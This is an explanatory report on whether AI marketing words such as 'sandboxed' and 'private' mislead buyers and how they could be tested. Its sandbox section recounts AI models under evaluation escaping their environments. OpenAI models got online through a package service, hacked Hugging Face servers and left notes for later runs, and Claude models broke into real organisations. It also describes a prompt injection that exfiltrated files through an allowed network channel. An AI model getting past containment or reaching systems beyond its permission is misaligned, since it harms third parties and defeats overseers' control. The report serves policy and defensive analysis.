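Papakonstantinou and colleagues insist that certifiers must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. They also want certifiers to publish their methods and be checked regularly for consistent results. They expect the basic tier to be affordable because leading laboratories already keep test results and incident records. Larkdesk's maker may have neither, so the worry about small firms remains.

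### The disputed questions of fact

Much of this argument depends on facts that neither side can settle by reasoning.

1. Do the words mislead people? Supporters of defined terms assume that buyers read "sandboxed" or "private" as a stronger promise than the seller can keep, and that they act on it. If most buyers dismiss the words as sales talk, reserving them would cost money and change little. If buyers believe them and hand over more sensitive files as a result, the case for intervention is much stronger, even by Mufarrige's standard.

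2. Can anyone test them? Certificates and reserved words both need a condition that a product can pass or fail. Such a condition looks easier to write for "private" than for "aligned". If the answer differs for each word, one policy for all four would be a mistake.

3. Do checkers stay honest? In the earlier example of the $100 and $20 assistants, if certification adds $5 per customer, the careful maker covers its costs only while fewer than about 31% of certified assistants are poor, assuming buyers know that share. A mark can therefore survive some bad certificates but not a large number. A reader who had studied the Fair Trade movement commented under *Beware safety-washing* that large companies' involvement seemed to have weakened its standards and multiplied weak certification schemes. The commenter called this weak evidence about AI, and still thought that AI companies should have some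 part in safety decisions.

4. Does present law already reach vague claims? If the FTC can win a case over "guardrailed" by showing what buyers took it to mean, a reserved word mainly saves time. If courts treat such words as puffery, sellers can go on using them until a legislature acts.

5. Have reserved words worked before? Sellers who lose "sandboxed" could switch to "isolated" or "contained". Winters and colleagues try to prevent this kind of evasion by covering any phrase that "indicates or implies" the forbidden meaning, but an enforcer would then have to prove what a phrase implies, and much of the simplicity would be lost. Other markets have reserved words for long enough to show whether sellers comply, whether they find substitutes and whether buyers understand the word that remains.

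## Do these words mislead people, and who is harmed?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how buyers understand "sandboxed" or "guardrailed". The closest evidence concerns driver-assistance systems, private browsing, and AI products that came with a label or a promise. Mufarrige's standard requires evidence that a word changes what people believe and that the belief changes what they do, but most of the research covers only beliefs.

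### "Autopilot" and its rivals

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, ran the survey in 2018. It covered five systems that control both steering and speed but need an attentive driver. Interviewers asked each person about two of the five system names, picked at random, without naming the brand or describing the system.

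IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) found that 48% of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot", which Tesla uses, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other name. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap on taking hands off the wheel is very unlikely to be due to chance.

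Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. That is probably true, since few of the drivers surveyed had used such a system, and owners can learn from the manual and the car's warnings. But advertisers mostly target people who have not yet bought the product. A more serious weakness is that many drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect Tesla's reputation as well as the word. The survey also measured what drivers believed, not how they drove.

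People's beliefs did not match what the systems could do. Cadillac's Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving in the right conditions, yet more people thought it was safe to let go of the wheel with Autopilot. A third of drivers wrongly thought hands-free driving was safe with Nissan's system, despite its modest name, "ProPilot Assist". If Tesla had renamed Autopilot and the share of drivers who believed this about it had dropped to 33%, more than two thirds of those who were mistaken would still have been mistaken.

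### "Private" browsing

A browser's private mode keeps no record of the session on the user's device, so it hides the session from other people who use the same computer, but not from websites, employers or internet providers. Even Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once recommended Chrome's version, Incognito, to people who wanted to avoid tracking by federal and state authorities.

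*Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) quoted Schmidt's advice and tested whether browsers' own explanations correct such mistakes. The researchers recruited 460 Americans online and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each person read one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve came from real browsers, and they wrote the thirteenth as a control, with vague promises to protect privacy and keep users safe. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations.

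They mostly understood what happens on their own computer. Wu and colleagues found that 94.8% knew the browser's menu would not list the pages they had visited. They did much worse on outside observers:

- 56.3% wrongly believed that nobody could link their searches to them while they were logged in to an account.
- 40.2% wrongly believed that nobody could estimate their location.
- 27.1% wrongly believed that private mode changed their protection against viruses.

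The browsers' real explanations helped very little. On the 14 situations with the same correct answer for every browser, readers of the vague control text got 10.4 right on average, while readers of two versions of Chrome's desktop text got 11.1 and 11.3. No other text led to significantly better scores than the control. Readers of the Opera mobile text, which included the promise "your secrets are safe", averaged 9.9, though that difference from the control could be chance.

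Chrome's text named people who could still see the user's activity, a little like a threat model. But Firefox's and Brave's desktop texts also mentioned employers and internet providers, and neither did significantly better than the control. Only about 35 people read each text, so the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. Because it called the feature "private browsing mode" for everyone, it also can't show how many people would have made the same mistakes under a plainer name.

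A lawsuit over Incognito concerned the same misunderstanding. Chrome users filed the class action in 2020, alleging that Google tracked their internet use even after they switched Incognito on. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2023, and the two sides then negotiated a settlement, according to Fortune (2024). Google agreed to delete billions of records and to change its explanations. The terms, filed in April 2024, still needed the judge's approval.

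The newer Chrome text in the experiment warned about websites, employers, schools and internet providers, but did not mention Google. Schneier on Security's *Class-Action Lawsuit against Google's Incognito Mode* (2024) explains that the settlement requires the Incognito start page to state that Google collects data. Larkdesk's maker could make the same omission by listing the strangers who can't read a customer's messages and leaving out its own staff.

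The users' lawyers valued the settlement at $5 billion to $7.8 billion, according to The Business Standard's *Google to destroy browsing data to settle 'incognito mode' lawsuit*. Users received no damages from the settlement but could sue individually. Winston & Strawn's *Google Agrees to Scrub Users' "Incognito" Browsing Data* (2024) reports that by May 2024 lawyers had filed claims for more than a thousand people in California's state courts. Because the class action ended before trial, no jury decided whether the word "Incognito" had misled anyone.

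### Labels and promises on AI products

The word "AI" can raise expectations by itself. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and falsely told them that AI would assist their movements in two of three rounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their expected performance 3.6 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with each supposed AI version. Their speed and accuracy did not change significantly.

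Several students described the supposed AI version of the mouse as smoother or faster. None suspected deception after using it, even when the interviewer asked about it. But the researchers had used technical descriptions, a staged setup error and a fake hand sensor to make their claims believable, so an advertisement with one hopeful adjective would probably have a weaker effect.

Studies of trust labels disagree. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found stronger effects when the stakes were high. Its interviews suggested that labels can ease worries about data but do less to ease worries about a model's performance. If so, a label would be more persuasive for "private" than for "guardrailed".

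Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much an adviser should invest. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance. A second got an AI supposedly certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, a third got an AI supposedly verified by a mathematical proof, and a fourth got a human adviser.

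| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested | Felt understanding of the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were not statistically significant, but the investment result is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the effect of verification from about €3,000 less invested to €12,000 more. People who read about the proof felt significantly surer that they understood the adviser, although they had learned very little about how it worked.

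The certified group also read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the verified group read a similar caveat. Few advertisers would print one. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a candid label, and people might have moved more money if the label had said only "certified".

Promises about memory can affect how freely people talk. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared two chatbots that asked people about loneliness on one day and hobbies on another. One introduced itself as a stranger that would not remember the conversation, and the other as a companion that would. People felt more comfortable opening up to the "stranger" when the questions about loneliness came first, but the difference was not significant when the questions about hobbies came first.

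The researchers logged everything both groups typed, though they did not read it. A seller could do the same and still say, in a narrow sense, that the chatbot remembers nothing. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the promise, because the two chatbots also described their relationship with the user differently. Feeling comfortable also doesn't necessarily mean revealing more.

The nearest evidence on willingness to delegate comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a small study of students who tried a general-purpose AI agent called OpenClaw. Of 20 students, 18 rated the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. They strongly supported a feature that would make the agent ask for approval before important actions, and many said they would use such an agent if it had safeguards. A seller who calls an agent "guardrailed" is offering what these students asked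 for, but the study did not test whether the word alone would satisfy them.

Some people discount what companies say. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who used AI tools for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Eight doubted the security and privacy information they found. Two felt reassured without taking in the details. One of these two had quickly grown bored with a privacy policy but said, "It made me feel a little bit better".

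Popularity mattered more than either. Fourteen of the 21 had chosen a tool partly because it was popular, and ten of those 14 took popularity as a sign of better protection. If most buyers think this way, a product's popularity misleads them more than the word "private" does. The group was too small to show how common each attitude is.

### Whether a disclaimer repairs the damage

Sellers often answer complaints about a bold word by pointing to a disclaimer. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested disclaimers on 2,610 people, who each talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no notice, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. Two more groups saw a warning that it might agree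 with them even when they were wrong, and for one of these the banner added that such agreement can harm relationships and wellbeing.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people followed its flattery about as much as before. The warnings did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to make amends, though the experiment could not rule out a small effect on how convinced they were.

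*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling users that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, but an "AI" label did not. The label probably told them nothing new, since 98% of people who weren't shown it also knew they were talking to a chatbot. Yet 29.5% of the people who weren't shown a label remembered seeing one. Sellers who defend a disclaimer with a survey of customers who recall reading it should therefore show that the survey included a control group that wasn't shown the disclaimer.

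Shoppers may also notice a label without using it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) explicitly warned some participants that a shopping chatbot would promote certain products, and marked those products "Sponsored". The paper suggests that these participants noticed the label but did not consider it when they weighed the chatbot's arguments.

A visible safety feature can make people more careful and also reassure them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that shows risk warnings during AI chats. Afterwards, 27 of 45 people reported being more cautious or less trusting when they used a chatbot without it. But 13 people described the tool as a reminder, check, source of reassurance or safety net. If a tool built to make people wary can reassure some of them, then a word sellers use to reassure customers, such as "guardrailed", could plausibly make some customers less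 careful.

### Harm from the product and harm from the word

A crash or a leak can result from a weak product, a misleading word or both. Asking what would have happened if the seller had described the same product accurately can help separate these causes.

Suppose 1,000 people consider using Larkdesk, and each person who connects an inbox has a 2% risk of a leak each year. If 600 would connect after reading an accurate description, but 750 connect after reading "sandboxed", the word raises the expected number of leaks from 12 to 15 a year. An accurate description would prevent the three extra leaks. Larkdesk's weakness contributes to all 15, so fixing it would prevent them all.

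**Overreliance.** In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under the side of a truck trailer in Florida, killing the driver. US investigators found in a preliminary report that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. IIHS cites the crash as an example of misuse and notes that Tesla's manual calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature". The driver may have misunderstood the name, but may equally have known the rule and ignored it. The crash is evidence of overreliance on Autopilot, but how much the name contributed is unknown. California's vehicle regulator later brought a case against Tesla over its naming, and lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety may also have to separate the product's behavior from its maker's promises.

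With AI toys, a parent reads the packaging but a child uses the product. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested several such toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* and found that their guardrails could break down in longer conversations. Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model, performed worst. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and it discussed sexual topics in detail. FoloToy suspended sales after the report, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models.

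PIRG's tests are good evidence of a faulty product, and Kumma could have harmed a child even if FoloToy had not mentioned safety in its advertising. The tests did not measure what parents understood from the marketing, or whether they left children alone with a toy because of it.

**Disclosure of secrets.** In 2025 some people's ChatGPT conversations turned up in public search results. One user interviewed by Cao and colleagues stopped logging in as a result and now asks ChatGPT only generic questions. To her, the company's practice looked different from what its privacy policy promised. That is one user's impression, and it does not show that the people whose conversations appeared had relied on the policy.

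People can also reveal secrets because they assume a chatbot is confidential, even when nobody has promised that it is. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used ChatGPT for mental health often wrongly assumed that it complied with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of adults in China who shared health information with chatbots, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes mistakenly, that it would stay confidential. A prominent statement that the chats are not confidential might correct this assumption, but a ban on the word "private" would not, because users bring the assumption from the doctor's office.

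**Poor purchasing by businesses.** There seems to be no public case of a business that bought an AI product because of one of these four words and lost money when the claim proved unfounded. Companies have little reason to publicise such a mistake, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees worried that a law firm's litigation strategy could reach the opposing side. She would have compared tools' privacy before using one for legal work if she could have found the information. A buyer who can't find it has to rely on the seller's adjectives or go without the tool.

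**Lost sales for careful sellers.** Akerlof's model predicts this harm, and Schneier's recollection of the firewall market fits it, but this harm too lacks a documented case involving an AI safety word. In the US, the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue a competitor whose false claims cost it sales. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) says that competitors are increasingly willing to use the Act against false claims about AI, but it describes no suit over a word such as "sandboxed".

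The law firm's account suggests one reason. If a product contains no AI, the claim "AI-powered" is literally false, and a court can presume that it deceived customers. If a claim is ambiguous, the company that sues usually needs a survey to show how customers understood it. "Guardrailed" is ambiguous, so a careful seller who wanted to sue would probably have to pay for the first proper study of what buyers think the word means.

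## Can "sandboxed" be tied to a test?

Testers can already check most of what a sandbox does, but only one part at a time, and a product that does well on one part may do badly on another.

### What a sandbox consists of

A sandbox has three parts. A boundary separates the code from the computer it runs on (the host). A policy sets which files the code can read or change and which network addresses it can contact. A persistence rule sets what remains after a run ends, such as files, passwords or downloaded programs.

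Suppose a buyer asks Larkdesk to add up some invoices, and Larkdesk writes a short program to do so. The boundary keeps the program from taking over the computer. The policy lets the program open the invoice folder but not the tax returns next to it, and stops it from uploading either. The third rule determines whether a copy of the invoices is still there when the next task starts.

Most technical arguments about sandboxes concern the boundary, and especially the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and hardware for every other program, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the host's kernel may gain control of the whole computer. The three common designs differ in how much of the host they share.

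| Design | What it shares with the host | What an attacker must usually break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or the software that sets up the container |
| User-space kernel | Very little of the host's kernel, because a substitute handles most requests | The substitute, and then the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The hardware, but not the kernel | The software that imitates a separate computer |

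According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued in a talk on 1 July 2026 that microVMs were clearly the best choice for running code written by AI agents, though not impossible to escape. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's security team also prefers full virtualisation. It considers gVisor, Google's user-space kernel, better than sharing the host's kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

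Sellers use all these designs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 sandboxes for AI agents, including the author's own. Twelve give the agent a separate kernel, and seven share the host's. The other three rely on limits built into a programming language's runtime or combine several methods. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but argues that some other comparisons depend on the threat model.

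Prasakis also distinguishes code that tries to damage the host from code that sends the user's data to a stranger or attacks other people's computers. A separate kernel helps mainly against damage to the host. If the network policy lets the code contact any website, a microVM won't stop it from uploading the invoices.

"Sandbox" can even describe a system with no isolation at all. In ToolEmu, a research tool from 2023, a language model simulates the results that an agent's tools would return. An agent can try to delete a folder without any real folder being deleted, so researchers can watch for dangerous behaviour cheaply and harmlessly. But if a seller tested an agent this way and called it "sandboxed", buyers would learn nothing about where the agent runs after they install it.

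### Five products and six measurements

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run code written by AI. Three use microVMs, one uses a user-space kernel and one uses containers. The researchers ran them on one Linux computer with their default settings, and added evidence from source code and public records. They measured six things:

- how many risky kernel features code inside the sandbox could reach
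- how much that code could learn about the host
- whether the operator could add further layers of protection
- how many security flaws in the underlying software had become public in two years
- how quickly fixes reached the product
- whether anyone publicly tests the underlying software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws

Three of the measurements show how poorly the design predicts the rest.

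| Product | Design | Risky kernel features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28 checks) | Adoption of security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | Current |
| E2B, run by the customer | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | Same version for 399 days |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | Current |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | Same version for at least 471 days |

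Attackers could use the 14 kernel features through known types of flaws. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM it may belong to the sandbox's own kernel rather than the host's. So although 12 of the features were reachable in Arrakis and 11 in Daytona, that doesn't mean Arrakis is easier to escape, because Daytona shares the host's kernel.

The figures on security fixes are easier to interpret. The makers of the underlying software usually released a fix on the day they announced the flaw, so most of the delay came from products that stayed on an old version. Arrakis, which Bhardwaj developed before joining OpenAI, missed 12 releases of its underlying software, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona kept up with fixes, but a hard-coded setting prevents operators from adding four of the seven standard Linux protections in the study. A certificate that covered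 only the design would have missed both problems.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask whether each product resists escape, hides the host's details, accepts extra protection and receives fixes promptly. They decline to combine the results into an overall ranking because operators have different worries, and because slow updates and weak isolation call for different repairs. None of the five products earned an unqualified yes on all four questions.

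Adding up the scores would have ranked Microsandbox first, even though it had the least evidence behind it. It earned three unqualified passes, more than any other product, and its underlying software had no published flaws. But the researchers found no public fuzzing or academic study of that software, so the lack of published flaws may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

The results also depended on small choices in the method. In Arrakis, 32 of the 33 threads, or parallel strands of work, have a filter that limits requests to the host's kernel. The main thread has none, so a check of that thread alone would have missed the filter. In an earlier version of the study, a wrong assumption about how Daytona is installed led to the conclusion that some fixes would never arrive. A standard for "sandboxed" would therefore have to specify the settings, the installation route and what testers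 inspect.

The study's threat model covers an organisation that runs untrusted code on its own machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not attempt real escapes or test whether one customer of a shared service could reach another's data. They also left network rules and password handling for later work. A customer who uses Larkdesk over the internet would need to know about all four.

### How an "isolated" environment reached Hugging Face

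On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models had been taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI wrote that such tests run in "a highly isolated environment", but in the same sentence it made an exception for installing software packages through a service that it hosted internally.

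That service could reach the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online and look for the test's answers. They got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. It also stressed, correctly, that the environment had given the models no direct internet access, but they were able to get online indirectly through the service.

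The rule about what survives between runs failed too. OpenAI gave each run its own environment and intended most agents to work alone, but the runs shared the package service. Agents left notes there for one another, so discoveries from one run helped agents in later ones. Deleting each sandbox at the end of its run would not have removed the notes.

The package service was the main way out, but the boundary around the code also failed. On 9 July, according to the technical report, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. This complicates The Stack's conclusion, published soon after the first announcement, that the design of the sandboxes had not been the problem. The report also describes the environment as using containers, although Bhardwaj had presented microVMs as OpenAI's approach about a week earlier.

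OpenAI had tested this sandbox before the incident, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's technical report explains that the controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time, which did not include groups of agents combining unknown flaws over several days. A seller who writes "tested sandbox" without saying what kind of attacker it was tested against therefore tells buyers hardly more than one who writes "sandbox".

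Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission. So some staff had evidence that agents could get past the isolation about eight weeks before the company publicly called the environment "highly isolated".

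No customer bought this environment, so the case is weak evidence about advertising, though California has since sued over the incident. It is much better evidence about testing, because OpenAI's changes show which limits it now thinks a sandbox needs:

- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Such code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled service that some tasks need.
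- Two separate sets of network controls enforce the limits, so that one failure is not enough to let an agent out.
- OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment.
- It is developing tools that use its own models to attack these limits regularly.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found a simpler failure, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

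Irregular, the security company that helped write the *AI Security Priorities* agenda, supplied the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the internet connection open, and neither company knew. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of records that its first search had missed.

The Claude models did not have to break out of anything, and someone could have disproved the claim in minutes by trying to open a web page from inside. Disproving OpenAI's claim would have taken a long and skilled attack. A useful test of "sandboxed" therefore needs both a check of the settings and a serious attempt to get past them.

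### How Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA describe containment

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how containment differs between the company's products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files for one session only. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works on the user's computer. Its sandbox lets it read files, restricts writing to the working folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only its settings folder and the folder the user selects.

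"Claude runs code in a sandbox" would be true of all three, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Bad code run in claude.ai can't affect the user's own files, while in Claude Code it could damage a programmer's current project.

Anthropic has described a case in which a sandbox worked as intended and data still got out. An outsider reported that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could make Claude send other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic to function, so its network policy allowed the transfer. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. The contract that Larkdesk forwarded by email in the earlier example leaked in much the same way, through a channel the product needed.

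Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the credentials of the user's own session. It now thinks of each approved address as permission to do everything possible there. A list of approved addresses is therefore only a starting point for a tester.

NVIDIA's guidance is closer to a checklist. It sets three mandatory controls for coding agents:

- Block network access except to approved places.
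- Block writing outside the working folder.
- Stop the agent from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are.

Beyond its mandatory rules, NVIDIA's guidance recommends several more, including a separate kernel, no reading outside the working folder, and regular deletion of the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, meets the mandatory rules on network access and on writing outside the folder. It falls short of two recommendations, because it lets the agent read files outside the folder and shares the host's kernel. This doesn't make Claude Code unsafe, since NVIDIA tells organisations to adapt its advice to their own risks, but it shows that two experienced security teams can set different requirements for a sandbox.

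OpenAI's technical report focuses on networks and shared services, presumably because those failed. OpenAI's new design is meant to keep the damage from spreading if attackers take over any single program, service or machine.

All three companies prefer limits that hold however the model behaves. Anthropic and NVIDIA also doubt that asking the user for permission is enough. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

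They disagree more about the kernel. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and NVIDIA recommends them, while Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results give Anthropic's choice some support. gVisor exposed the fewest risky features and had no published escape flaws in the two years they covered, whereas two of the three microVM systems had at least one. Virtual machines also have a practical drawback, since the isolation that contains Claude Cowork prevents customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it.

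The choice of kernel may matter less than this debate suggests. Anthropic reports that gVisor and its virtual machine software have been dependable, and that the failure was in a network filter it had built itself. OpenAI's models got out mainly through a package service. A legal definition that required only a microVM would not have covered the main weakness in either case.

### A claim that a tester could find false

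Suppose Larkdesk's maker wants to advertise this:

> Larkdesk runs in a secure sandbox.

No test could settle whether that claim is true. "Secure" doesn't specify against whom, and "Larkdesk runs" suggests that the whole product is inside the sandbox, which is often untrue. NVIDIA warns that many agents sandbox only the commands they run, leaving other parts of the product outside. Anthropic moved the part of Cowork that directs Claude's work out of the virtual machine because the product had become unusable whenever the machine failed. Only the code that Claude runs stays inside.

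An earlier example limited Larkdesk's code to twelve listed tools. A fuller claim would cover the boundary, the policy and what survives, and would name the attacker:

> When Larkdesk 4.2 writes and runs code, that code runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel. It can read and change only the folder you choose. It cannot send data to the internet, directly or through another service. When the task ends, we delete the virtual machine and keep only the files in your folder. We install security fixes for the virtual machine within 14 days of their release. These limits hold even if a hostile email causes Larkdesk to write harmful code. They do not cover messages that Larkdesk sends from your email account.

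A tester could try to disprove each part separately.

| Part of the claim | Result that would prove it false |
|---|---|
| Own kernel | The code turns out to be running on the host's kernel. |
| Only the chosen folder | The code reads or changes a marked file that the tester put somewhere else. |
| No data to the internet | Anything from inside arrives, by any route, at a server the tester controls. |
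| Nothing else survives | A note left during one task turns up in a later one. |
| Fixes within 14 days | A version with a known flaw is still running on day 15. |

OpenAI's environment would have failed because data reached the internet and notes survived between runs. Anthropic's test environments would have failed the internet test on the first attempt. Cowork could not truthfully make the internet claim, because it has to contact Anthropic. If Larkdesk needs a similar connection, its maker would have to name the exception, and the tester would have to look for ways to misuse it.

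The claim also needs a warning about the files that stay in the folder. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security found that programs outside the sandboxes of four popular coding agents trusted files the agents had written inside them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

An inspector can confirm the kernel and the date of the last fix directly. For the other limits, a pass covers only the attacks that the tester tried, so the tester should also report how long the attempt lasted. OpenAI found that agents that could reason more were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the exchange of notes, so a sandbox that holds for an hour may not hold for a week. Passing a test with last year's models may also be weak evidence that the sandbox can contain this year's.

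These five conditions could define "sandboxed" for the disclosure rule suggested earlier, which would allow the word only beside a statement of what the code can reach. The hardest choice would be where to set the minimum. If the definition required a separate kernel, Anthropic could not use the word for claude.ai, despite gVisor's good results. A strict minimum could also discourage lighter sandboxes that people find easier to use. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in any sandbox. The definition would probably work better if it made sellers name the type of boundary instead of requiring a particular one, and kept the pass-or-fail conditions for files, network access, leftover data and security fixes.

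## Can "private" be tied to a test?

Most of what "private" covers is easier to define than a sandbox, because the seller has already decided how long to keep messages and what to do with them. But outsiders can seldom check whether the seller follows those decisions.

### Six questions inside one word

A buyer who wants to know how private Larkdesk is needs six answers:

1. Who can read a prompt, meaning whatever the user types or uploads?
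2. Where does Larkdesk process it?
3. How long does the company keep the prompt and the answer?
4. Does the company train models on them?
5. Do employees or contractors review them?
6. What can a court make the company keep or hand over?

A company might never train on its customers' prompts and still keep them for ten years. In November 2026, Google began letting people keep their Gemini chat history without contributing it to training, according to Bonggolto's *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google's training pipeline* (2026). The change affected the fourth answer, about training, but not the third, about retention.

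### What six developers put in their policies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared the answers of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices that new users see. This gave them 28 documents, which they sorted by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. A second researcher checked each person's work.

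All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Anthropic had asked users for permission, but announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless users objected. The companies usually did not train on business customers' chats unless those customers agreed.

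The companies differed more on how long they kept chats. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but kept them for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. King and colleagues concluded that every company seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate abuse or check quality.

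Google and OpenAI warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Removing the account name doesn't always hide who wrote a chat. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

The study covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and some of the policies have changed since. The researchers also had to interpret vague wording, and generally counted "may use" as "uses". Their text and summary table disagree about whether Google offered a clear way to opt out of training. Even so, they needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone, and few people who see the word "private" in an advertisement will read that much.

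### When "deleted" and "shared" meant something else

In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the chats as possible evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now it had to keep them, including those of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, but it kept the ones it had already saved.

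OpenAI opposed the order, and its promise to delete chats had always depended on the law allowing it. Privacy policies tend to include this condition (Meta's lets the company keep information to "comply with legal obligations"), but it doesn't appear on a delete button. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose contracts barred the company from storing their chats. A company can't preserve what it never stores, so a short answer to the third question also improves the answer to the sixth.

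In the second case, ChatGPT conversations turned up in search results. Users had shared them through a link, and OpenAI had let search engines index them. The company withdrew the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also opened shared chats to search engines, with the user's name removed. In June 2025 journalists found intimate medical and legal questions in the public feed of Meta's AI app. Users had posted them there, apparently without realising that strangers could read them.

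In each of these products the user had pressed a button to share. But someone who sends a link to a colleague probably expects only the colleague to read it. "Private unless you share it" is an incomplete promise if the seller doesn't say who can see a shared chat.

### Five technical meanings

Policies and contracts tell a company what it may do with a prompt. Some technical methods also limit what it can do, though the word "private" might refer to any of these:

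| What the seller may mean | Whom it keeps out | Who can still read the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the user's device | The company and anyone on the network | Anyone who can unlock or hack the device |
| Encryption in transit | Anyone who taps the connection | The company, once the prompt arrives |
| End-to-end encryption | Everyone between the two ends | Whoever controls either end |
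| "Zero data retention" contract | Anyone who searches the company's records later | The company, while it answers |
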